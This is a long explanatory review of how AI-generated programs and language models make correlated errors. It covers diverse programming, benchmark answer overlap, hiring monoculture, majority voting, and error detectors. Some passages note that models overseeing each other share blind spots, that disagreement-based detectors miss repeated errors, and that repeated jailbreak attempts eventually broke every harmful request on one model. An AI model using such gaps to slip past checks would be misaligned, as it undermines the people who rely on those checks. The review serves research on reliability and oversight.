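On the third problem, called 3n + 1, the AI programs did better than the human ones. At one failure in 10,000, the gain was about 3,300 for two AI programs and 168 for two human ones. The program receives two numbers and has to find the longest of certain sequences that start anywhere between them. About 43% of the human programs failed on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests. Exactly 3,725 tests give the larger number first, so many people presumably assumed that the smaller number would come first. Programs from open-weight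 models also did poorly on those tests, which suggests that they relied on the same assumption. Programs from commercial models failed on them only about 2.5% of the time, but this problem has been online for decades, and the models may have learned about this mistake from discussions of the problem.

Pairing one human program with one AI program usually worked best. On 3n + 1, the gain from a mixed pair was 6,342 at one failure in 10,000. On the problem where the gain was 119 for two AI programs and 212 for two human programs, it was 407 for a mixed pair. In some groups of programs, a mixed pair did better than it would have if failures were independent. This is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller's model allows.

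The largest gains in the study should be treated with caution because they depend on very few faulty programs. With 5,000 tests, a program that fails any test has a failure rate of at least one in 5,000. A group can therefore average one failure in ten million only if at most one program in 2,000 fails any test, and the gain then depends on whether those few programs happen to fail on the same tests. Almeida and colleagues found a gain of more than 2.9 million when they paired human programs with those of open-weight models on 3n + 1, but they call the figure deceptive because almost all of the gain came from the human program.

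The same caution applies to their finding that mixing languages helps a lot. On 3n + 1, pairing an AI-written C++ program with an AI-written Java program gave a gain of about 44,000, more than double the 20,000 expected if the programs failed independently. But only five of the 1,698 C++ programs from commercial models failed any tests. Ron and colleagues found little benefit from mixing languages, and Nogueira and colleagues found a small one. The result from Nogueira and colleagues is the best estimate for an ordinary task because it comes from 224 problems.

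### Code that only looks different

Some projects use AI to make programs differ but don't measure how those programs fail. *PatchyBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, 2026) deals with systems in which several servers have to agree even if some of them fail or are attacked. All the servers usually run the same code, so one bug can make them all fail. The researchers had language models rewrite up to 65% of that code, then checked that each variant passed its tests and compiled into a different program. They consider it an open question whether different models write code with fully independent faults.

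The evidence suggests that different code is not enough to make programs fail independently. The contest programs from different models were much less alike in their text than those from the same model, but they still failed together far more often than expected by chance. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar result for security. Three models given identical requests for small automation programs introduced largely the same vulnerabilities, and only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model. An attacker who found one of the shared vulnerabilities could use it against programs from every model.

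Similar code is not a sign of correctness either. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) had ten small models each suggest ten fixes for each of 525 bugs in Java software. The best model fixed 112 bugs, and 205 were fixed by at least one model. The researchers then kept ten suggestions per bug and counted a success if any of the ten passed the tests. Keeping one suggestion from each model fixed 97 bugs. Keeping the ten that most resembled the other suggestions fixed only 22 to 25, depending on the measure of similarity. This may be partly because ten near-copies offer little more than one chance of success, but the researchers also found that the models often converged on the same wrong fix.

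### How the two main studies differ

Ron and colleagues ran each program a million times, so they could detect faults that cause only one failure in thousands of inputs. But they tested only one task, and each combination of tool, model and language wrote only one program. A single geometrical mistake determined nearly all their results. If a few more models had avoided it, voting would have looked much better, and if it had appeared in more than half the programs, voting would have made failures from that mistake more common. The task has been in the research literature since the 1980s, so the models may have seen discussions of it.

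Nogueira and colleagues can separate the effects of model, language and prompt, and with 224 problems, no single mistake dominates their results. But they ran about 30 tests per problem, so they could measure only fairly frequent failures. They also left out problems that most programs got almost entirely right or mostly wrong, so their figure of 0.43 describes problems of medium difficulty. Their models wrote each program in one go, whereas Ron's agents could run and correct their code.

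Contest problems have precise specifications, and Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes them a best case for independence, because real software has more ambiguities for models to misread in the same way. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) gives this some support. Its two methods for choosing among AI-written circuit designs both chose a wrong design in 16.1% of cases, compared with the 9.4% expected if their errors were independent. Joint errors were most common for designs whose specifications tend to leave some behavior unstated. On the other hand, short programs leave little room for different approaches, which was Avizienis and Lyu's complaint about the interceptor task.

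Neither study shows how the latest models behave. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly because of their cost, and newer models have since replaced the ones that Ron and colleagues used. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but this helps a vote only if the mistakes they share also become rarer.

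## How often different language models give the same wrong answer

Shared mistakes are easier to count in multiple-choice tests than in programs, because every model answers the same questions and each answer is a single letter. Researchers can count how often two models are both wrong and how often, when both are wrong, they choose the same option. The second figure matters because matching wrong answers can win a vote.

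### What chance would give

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. If each also picks at random among the three wrong options, they give the same wrong answer in a third of those cases, or on about 1.3% of all questions. Both are right on 64%, so when they agree, they are wrong about one time in 49.

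Now suppose that each model still scores 80%, but both are wrong on 10% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They then share a wrong answer on 6% of questions and the right answer on 70%, so when they agree, they are wrong about one time in 13. Their individual scores don't measure how often they make the same mistake.

If two models each choose a wrong answer at random on a multiple-choice question with k options, one of them correct, their answers match with probability 1/(k − 1). This baseline assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, and much of the disagreement over these measurements is about that assumption.

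### A survey of more than 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed three collections of answers. Two came from public leaderboards with questions on school, university and professional subjects. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other leaderboard, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, covered openly available models and used harder questions, most with ten options. For the third collection, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

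| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected by chance | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs of models above chance | 97.5% | 100% |
| Effect of sharing a developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Effect of sharing a base architecture | not measured | +7.6 points |
| Effect of both models being more accurate | +13.6 points | +5.0 points |

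The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates how agreement changes with one characteristic while the others stay fixed. "More accurate" means one standard deviation above the average model. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong option in about 60% of their joint errors. If both are more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Using models from two companies reduces agreement on HELM much less than choosing two more accurate models increases it. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture has the larger effect.

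The regression probably makes these effects look more certain than they are. It treats the 60,726 pairs of Hugging Face models as separate observations, but they involve only 349 models, and one unusual model affects 348 pairs.

The 60% figure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which another regression in the appendix includes. On HELM, when at least one of two typical models from different companies is wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 24% of the time. The median model is right on 74% of questions, according to the response data in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*. If two models with that accuracy made errors independently, they would give the same wrong answer only about 5% of the time when at least one was wrong.

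Some pairs of models gave almost identical answers, so a vote that included both would in effect have counted one model twice. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of questions, compared with the 5% expected if their errors were independent. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

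For the résumés, the researchers subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, since a person who scores a résumé too low makes every model seem to overrate it.

### Effects on grading and hiring

Kim and colleagues graded language models using another model's answers as the key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Suppose the grading model is wrong on 15 questions out of 100, and a weaker model answers five of those correctly and gives the same wrong answer on seven. The five correct answers are marked wrong and the seven wrong answers are marked right, so the weaker model's score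 is two points too high.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms chose among different language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, three-quarters would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Some of those rejections may be deserved, since a weak applicant should do badly with every firm.

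In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Firms that all used the same randomly chosen model were the least likely of those using AI to hire the best applicants. Firms did best when they used the latest model from each AI company. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy mattered more.

However, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all firms used the same model, because a person whom one firm wanted had offers from many firms and could choose. Sending out more applications helped less when firms shared a model. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

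*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that a shared system can combine several models. In its simulations, firms that all used the same combination of many algorithms hired slightly better than firms that each used a different algorithm.

### Tempting wrong options

More accurate models may agree on errors more often simply because of which questions they still get wrong. For example, a test might have 100 questions with four options each, including ten with a wrong option that misleads every model. Two strong models that answer the other 90 correctly would score 90% and agree on every error. Two weaker models that know the same 50 of those 90 answers and guess on the other 40 would score about 60%. They would also agree on the ten misleading questions, but their wrong guesses would mostly differ, so they would choose the same wrong option on only 54% of the questions they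 both get wrong.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the leaderboard data with this in mind. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They used a formula from educational testing, in which the chance that model j handles item i correctly is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how much ability matters for that item, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Each option of each question counts as a separate item, so the formula can represent a wrong option that is hard to reject. Allowing for difficulty removed most of the excess agreement and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

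But the formula estimates difficulty from the models' answers, so if every model in the sample has learned the same falsehood, it treats the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed independent, but they began to look correlated as the researchers added other companies' models. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough formula can attribute any pattern of agreement to difficulty. They could not determine whether difficulty explained the agreement among the HELM models. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that matched their makers more closely than their subject strengths, which points to a shared origin.

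*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), an earlier analysis that uses its own measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It largely dismissed difficulty as an explanation, because when it sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly, similarity was about the same at every level, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. However, the share of correct answers doesn't show whether a question is hard because one wrong option is tempting or because several are.

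Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models answer each question on ten benchmarks five times. They compared how often two models gave the same wrong answer with how often wrong answers from the other 36 matched on the same question, so the baseline accounted for wrong options that many models choose. They also compared how the models wrote by measuring how much space a compression program saved when it stored two models' answers to open-ended prompts together.

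Pairs of models that wrote most alike scored 0.167 for shared wrong answers, and pairs that wrote least alike scored 0.086, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Both scores are above chance even after allowing for tempting wrong options. But the baseline assumes that two models are wrong on the same questions only as often as their overall error rates imply, so part of the excess may come from questions that are hard for all models.

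Language models can make the same errors because a question is difficult or because their training was similar. In Eckhardt and Lee's probability model, differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make program versions fail together. The cause of shared errors doesn't change the result of a vote among existing models, but it matters when choosing another model to add. A model with different training could avoid a falsehood that the others had learned, but if the question itself is misleading, it might choose the same wrong option.

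### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong on a question, models that know the right answer all appear to make the same mistake. Errors in the key alone can therefore make models' errors look more correlated as the models improve. Suppose that the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 four-option questions, and that models otherwise err independently and choose at random among the wrong options. Two models that know 60% of the right answers will give the same answer on 36% of the questions that both are marked wrong on, close to the 33% expected by chance. For two models that know 95%, the figure is 89%.

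*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the answers of 37 models to a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option, which was counted as wrong under the answer key. For six of those seven questions, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

Other checks suggest that flawed questions and wrong answer keys are common in older tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that correcting or removing flawed questions often cut models' errors by more than half. On one set of arithmetic problems, about 75% of errors involved badly written or mislabeled questions. In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42–48% of the five most accurate models' errors were on images flagged as mislabeled. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes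 how mistakes spread when new benchmarks reuse old questions along with their answer keys.

The models' answers cannot show whether an answer key is wrong. None of the 71 HELM models gave the official answer to one question about election law, and five of the six responses that Stanford AIMS Lab displays give the same other option. That option may be misleading, or the key may be wrong, and only someone who knows the law can tell which.

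### Shared training data and copying

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models can reproduce factual errors in that text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 of them. If the models had erred independently and equally often, each would have had to be wrong on about 49% of the questions to produce that many shared errors.

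A comparison of architectures gives some indirect evidence that training data contributes to shared mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared Falcon3 Mamba, which has an unusual architecture, with models that use the common transformer architecture. Before fine-tuning, Mamba's mistakes resembled those of the Falcon transformer, from the same developer, more than those of other companies' transformers. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the Falcon transformer was most similar to other companies' transformers, perhaps because the developers used similar instruction data. This comparison included only a few small models.

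Companies may also train models on the output of other companies' models, which would pass on mistakes directly. The near-identical errors of the Google and Writer models suggest some direct connection, but they do not show what it was. None of these surveys measured the effect of training on another model's output, which would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without it.

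Training models to give the answers people prefer may also lead different models to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained three small models this way and found that their errors became slightly less correlated. However, they used only about 200 examples and 100 training steps, far fewer than a company would use.

Two models may also give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because they favor the same letter when they guess. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options for 24 models and found such a preference, but it came mainly from one very small model, so it is unlikely to explain much of the agreement between strong models.

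### Newer models

The best model in the HELM data was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Hossain and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, by asking them to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. With only two choices, models that are both wrong always give the same answer. On 400 pairs of responses from the RewardBench benchmark, the models were right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

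A majority vote among the three models was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than their average of 92%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. On a set of questions about safety, the models averaged 71% and the vote only 68%.

Using models from different companies did little to reduce correlated errors. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between leading models and much weaker open ones. On RewardBench, adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation among leading models. However, the researchers measured difficulty by the weaker models' errors, which may not show what is hard for a strong model.

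Wrong reference labels could produce a similar pattern. If 3% of the labels were wrong and strong models were otherwise independent and 95% accurate, their errors would appear correlated at about 0.33. For one of these models and an independent model that is 65% accurate, the apparent correlation would be about 0.06. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing up to 10% of them at random, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they report this test for the weaker models, which make so many real errors that a few wrong labels matter less.

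Voting also did badly on questions about Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer.

### Open-ended answers

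When answers are open-ended, two models are very unlikely to invent the same thing by chance, so even a small overlap suggests a common cause. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined references to nonexistent parts of software libraries in Rust code. It found that 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. Overlap therefore depends on the kind of mistake, even within one programming language.

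Models' errors seem to be more strongly correlated when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, versus a typical 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. But forecasters share errors whenever an event surprises them all. Two people who independently give every event a 50% chance have perfectly correlated errors. The 0.77 figure therefore cannot be compared directly with figures from tests whose answers are already knowable.

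### Agents doing long tasks

A benchmark question usually requires one answer, while an agent may take hundreds of steps, use tools and correct its own work. Long-running agents also rarely produce exactly matching results, so researchers have to decide which failures count as the same. Tieman and Markou left out tools and memory, which they expect could either increase or reduce the differences between models.

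Feedback from tools can remove some shared mistakes. If two models invent the same Rust module, an agent that tries to compile their code will get an error. Other mistakes produce no warning. The coding agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment could run their programs, but many still used the wrong circle.

Long tasks also give agents more chances to make the same mistake. Suppose each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of containing a problem that misleads every model. About 39% of tasks would contain at least one such problem, and all the agents would fail those tasks unless they noticed and fixed their mistakes. Benchmarks with one answer per question do not measure how often agents recover, or whether different agents notice the same problems.

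Gradient Institute (2026) warns that several agents can check a piece of work and all approve it because they share a weakness. Agents that can read each other's messages may also copy each other's mistakes or build on them, which cannot happen on a test that each model takes alone.

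## Sampling one model many times and taking a vote

Many systems draw repeated samples from a single model. With a reliable checker, extra samples keep helping, but voting usually stops improving within about a hundred samples.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage, or pass@k, is the success rate that a system would have with k samples per task and a perfect checker. Drawing exactly k samples per task gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number N, count the c samples that are right on each task, and calculate how often a random selection of k samples would include a right one:

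pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k).

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N samples, and C(N − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples that are all wrong. If one of ten samples is right, half of all selections of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that putting the observed success rate c/N into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula for a task with solve rate p, consistently underestimates coverage. The formula levels off as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In the example, this method gives only 0.41.

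Coverage can also make a model look better than it is, since ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, checked for lucky answers by reading the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school math problems. The steps were valid in more than 90% of them.

### Why coverage rises slowly

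Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from open models. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of reported problems in real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. With five attempts, the DeepSeek model solved more of these problems than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, for less than a third of the price.

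The later gains took far more samples. On 128 competition math problems, the coverage of Llama 3 8B was 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. If all the problems had been equally hard for the model, coverage would have reached 98.4% with about 240 samples.

The slowdown comes from problems with solve rates near zero. After k samples, most unsolved problems have solve rates below about 1/k, so how fast coverage rises depends on how many such problems the benchmark contains.

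Suppose that the share of problems with a solve rate below p is proportional to pᵇ when p is small. The share that remains unsolved is then roughly proportional to k⁻ᵇ, which is called a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves this and, under mild conditions, the converse: coverage can follow a power law only if solve rates near zero have this pattern. (The exact result is about the negative logarithm of coverage, which nearly equals the unsolved share once most problems are solved.)

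The exponent b determines how quickly extra samples reduce the share of unsolved problems. If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1, and 100 samples leave about 1% of problems unsolved. If b is 0.5, which is close to the result for Llama 3 8B, it takes 100 times as many samples to reduce the unsolved share tenfold. If b is 0.3, it takes ten times as many samples to halve it.

The researchers tested the explanation on the solve rates of Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 math problems, and on data from repeated attempts to trick models into answering 159 harmful requests. In both cases, success on each item rose exponentially while the average followed a power law. The one exception was Llama 3 8B on the harmful requests, where average success rose faster than a power law allows. Repeated attempts on that model eventually worked for every request, so there was no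 group of nearly impossible requests to slow the rise in the average.

This also lets researchers forecast coverage with less compute, by fitting a distribution to the solve rates and using it to calculate coverage for any k. On simulated data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of extending the coverage curve.

Extra samples sometimes bring no gain. In Brown and colleagues' tests, no Pythia model solved any of the programming contest problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

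### What a vote converges on

When there is no checker, the usual method comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The user asks the model to write out its reasoning, samples several different lines of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. On all four models in that paper, this method was clearly more accurate than generating one answer by picking the most likely token at every step.

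With enough samples, a vote settles on the model's most likely answer, but the number needed depends on how the wrong answers are spread. The next table gives the chance that the right answer wins the vote, with ties broken at random, when the model again answers correctly 40% of the time. In the middle column, one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, and the other 15% of samples are wrong answers that all differ.

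| Samples | No two wrong answers match | One wrong answer comes up 45% of the time | All wrong answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 71% | 45% | 32% |
| 15 | 99.5% | 42% | 21% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 29% | 2% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | 4% | nearly 0% |

The model is equally accurate in all three cases, so a user cannot tell from its accuracy on single answers whether voting will help. In the middle column, the right answer's chance of winning the vote first rises and then falls. A small vote eliminates the stray wrong answers, which helps both of the leading answers. After that, extra samples mainly make the more common of the two more likely to win.

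### How much of the coverage a vote captures

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analyzed 256 samples from a small Llama model for each of 500 math problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The vote's accuracy leveled off at 45% after about 64 samples, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one right sample, rose to 88%. So for about 43% of the problems, the model produced a right answer that the vote did not choose.

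The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's correct answers therefore came from problems where most samples were wrong but the wrong answers were scattered, as in the first column of the table.

Drawing far more samples does little to close the gap. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 on the competition math problems, the coverage of Llama 3 8B rose by more than 15 points. They tried three ways of choosing an answer: a plain vote, a scoring model that picked the best answer, and a vote weighted by those scores. The largest improvement with any of them was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A vote cannot use the new successes, because an answer that appears once in 1,000 samples hardly affects which answer is most common.

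Some researchers summarize the value of extra votes with an effective number of votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two samples' errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which describes lessons from a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives an example in which ρ is 0.3 and eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent votes. However many samples are drawn, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

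Bay and Yearick use the same formula but argue that it measures how precisely the samples estimate a model's average accuracy, and that it does not limit how accurate a vote can be. Suppose a model answers two-choice questions and is right 60% of the time on half of them and 90% of the time on the other half. The correlation is 0.12, which limits the effective number of samples to about eight. Eight independent votes with the same average accuracy of 75% would be right about 93% of the time. But the model is right more than half the time on every question, so a large enough vote would get them all right.

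The formula is useful for planning a benchmark. Bay and Yearick found correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 for the models in Brown and colleagues' data, almost entirely because some problems were harder than others. With correlations that high, even 10,000 samples per problem estimate average accuracy only about as well as two independent ones, so adding problems improves the estimate more than adding samples.

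### When more calls make the vote worse

*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* found that accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of calls increases. This can happen because accuracy improves on easy questions faster than it declines on hard ones.

For example, suppose that all questions have two possible answers, and that a model is right 85% of the time on half of them and 45% of the time on the rest. One call is right 65% of the time on average. A vote among five calls is right 69% of the time, because it corrects most of the errors on the easier questions and adds few on the harder ones. With 25 calls, the vote is right on nearly all the easier questions, but it is wrong more often on the harder ones, and the average is back to 65%. The average falls to 58% with 101 calls and approaches 50% as more calls are added.

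*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. It counts voting as backfiring on a question if a vote among 64 samples is less likely to be right than a single sample. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that this happened on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions for two of the models.

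Those percentages don't mean that average accuracy fell. If voting lowers the chance of a right answer from 20% to zero on 60% of questions and raises it from 70% to 100% on the others, it backfires on most questions but leaves the average at 40%.

One remedy would be to vote only on questions where voting will help. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tried to identify these questions from only a few samples, but neither the level of agreement among the samples nor the model's uncertainty about each token worked.

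### Errors that a model repeats

Comparing repeated answers doesn't reveal an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's answer with randomness turned off, then drew 15 more with moderate randomness. They counted a self-consistent error if the first answer was wrong and all 15 others meant the same thing.

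This test is strict because all 15 samples have to match. A wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time passes less than half the time, so the count leaves out many errors that would easily win a vote.

Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

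Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar pattern in three sizes of GPT-4.1. The data were 265,000 samples collected by 53 students, who each drew 50 samples per question on GPQA-Diamond and a set of competition math problems. In 77% of cases on GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of the largest model's samples agreed, and in 48% of those cases the most common answer was wrong. The largest model's samples agreed more often than the middle model's, but the largest model was no more accurate.

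Many of these errors recurred when other students wrote their own prompts. Ding measured the share of questions on which every student who tested a model got at least 80% agreement and at most 30% right answers. It was 9% for the smallest model, about 14% for the middle one and 28% for the largest. Part of the agreement arose because the models tended to pick options in certain positions. A smaller check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 found the same overconfidence in the strongest model.

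Any detector that relies on disagreement between samples will miss an error that the model repeats every time. Semantic entropy, for example, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. If all the answers fall into one group, the score is zero, whether that shared answer is right or wrong.

Tan and colleagues scored detectors by how often each one rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Scores below 0.5 are possible because a model sometimes varies its right answers, which makes them look more doubtful than an error it always repeats.

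Detectors that read a model's internal activity did better, but they were also worse at catching self-consistent errors than other errors. A second model can sometimes help catch them. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

### Reasoning models

Most of the models above answer after little or no reasoning. Newer ones often write a long chain of reasoning first, which developers train them to do well. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one usually mixes up the effect of reasoning with differences in size and training. Althoubi avoided this by using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. He drew eight samples for each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched.

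| Benchmark | Model | Wrong answers match, reasoning off | Wrong answers match, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 38% | 51% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | Qwen3-8B | 14% | 26% |
| AIME | Qwen3-32B | 10% | 19% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-32B | 61% | 74% |

The chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, including four on two other benchmarks. It was also higher in all nine comparisons that had enough data when Althoubi included only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. This restriction matters because a model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so the problems it still gets wrong might be the most misleading ones.

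Voting should help less when wrong answers match. But whether they match matters almost only on problems where fewer than half the samples are right, and reasoning reduced the share of such problems from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors that a single sample would make, with or without reasoning.

Weighting votes by the model's apparent confidence didn't help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods with eight models on the five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time.

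Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 questions from recent mathematics competitions. A vote among 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect way of choosing among them could not have corrected the other 57%.

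They then drew eight more answers from the same model and replaced the winner of the vote if at least five agreed on a different answer. This rarely changed the result, because when the first vote was wrong, the new answers usually did not agree on any one answer. Asking the model to write programs that computed the answer worked better. Under the same rule, the programs corrected 2.8 wrong votes and overturned 0.7 right ones per 100 cases.

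Repeating a whole vote may produce the same wrong winner. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested models on planning sequences of tool calls. It examined 25 tasks that Qwen3.5-9B failed because the vote chose a wrong plan. On 24 of them, the same wrong plan won again in another independent run.

Some models vary so little between samples that voting cannot change the answer. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on legal documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 12 identical answers to each of 30 questions. Across the four models in the test, voting among three answers to the same prompt raised or lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

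### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes using voting with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models that write out all the moves by themselves usually succeed with up to five or six disks and almost always fail with more.

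Meyerson and colleagues made every move a separate task. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move. Most moves needed only three calls, and the system automatically made more for the difficult ones.

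If each sample is right with probability p, all wrong samples agree, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose a single sample is wrong once in 1,000 times. Without voting, the system would make about 1,050 errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes would give it about a 35% chance of making none. Requiring a lead of three would cut the chance of an error to about one in a billion per move and raise the chance of an error-free solution to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

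Voting on single moves was essential. If each sample had covered 10,000 moves at the same error rate, fewer than one in 20,000 would have been entirely right, and two samples would hardly ever have matched.

The formula assumes that every move has the same error rate, so the researchers checked whether errors recurred. They ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move failed both times. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if a move that failed once had a 20% chance of failing again, the test would find no repeated failures about one time in ten.

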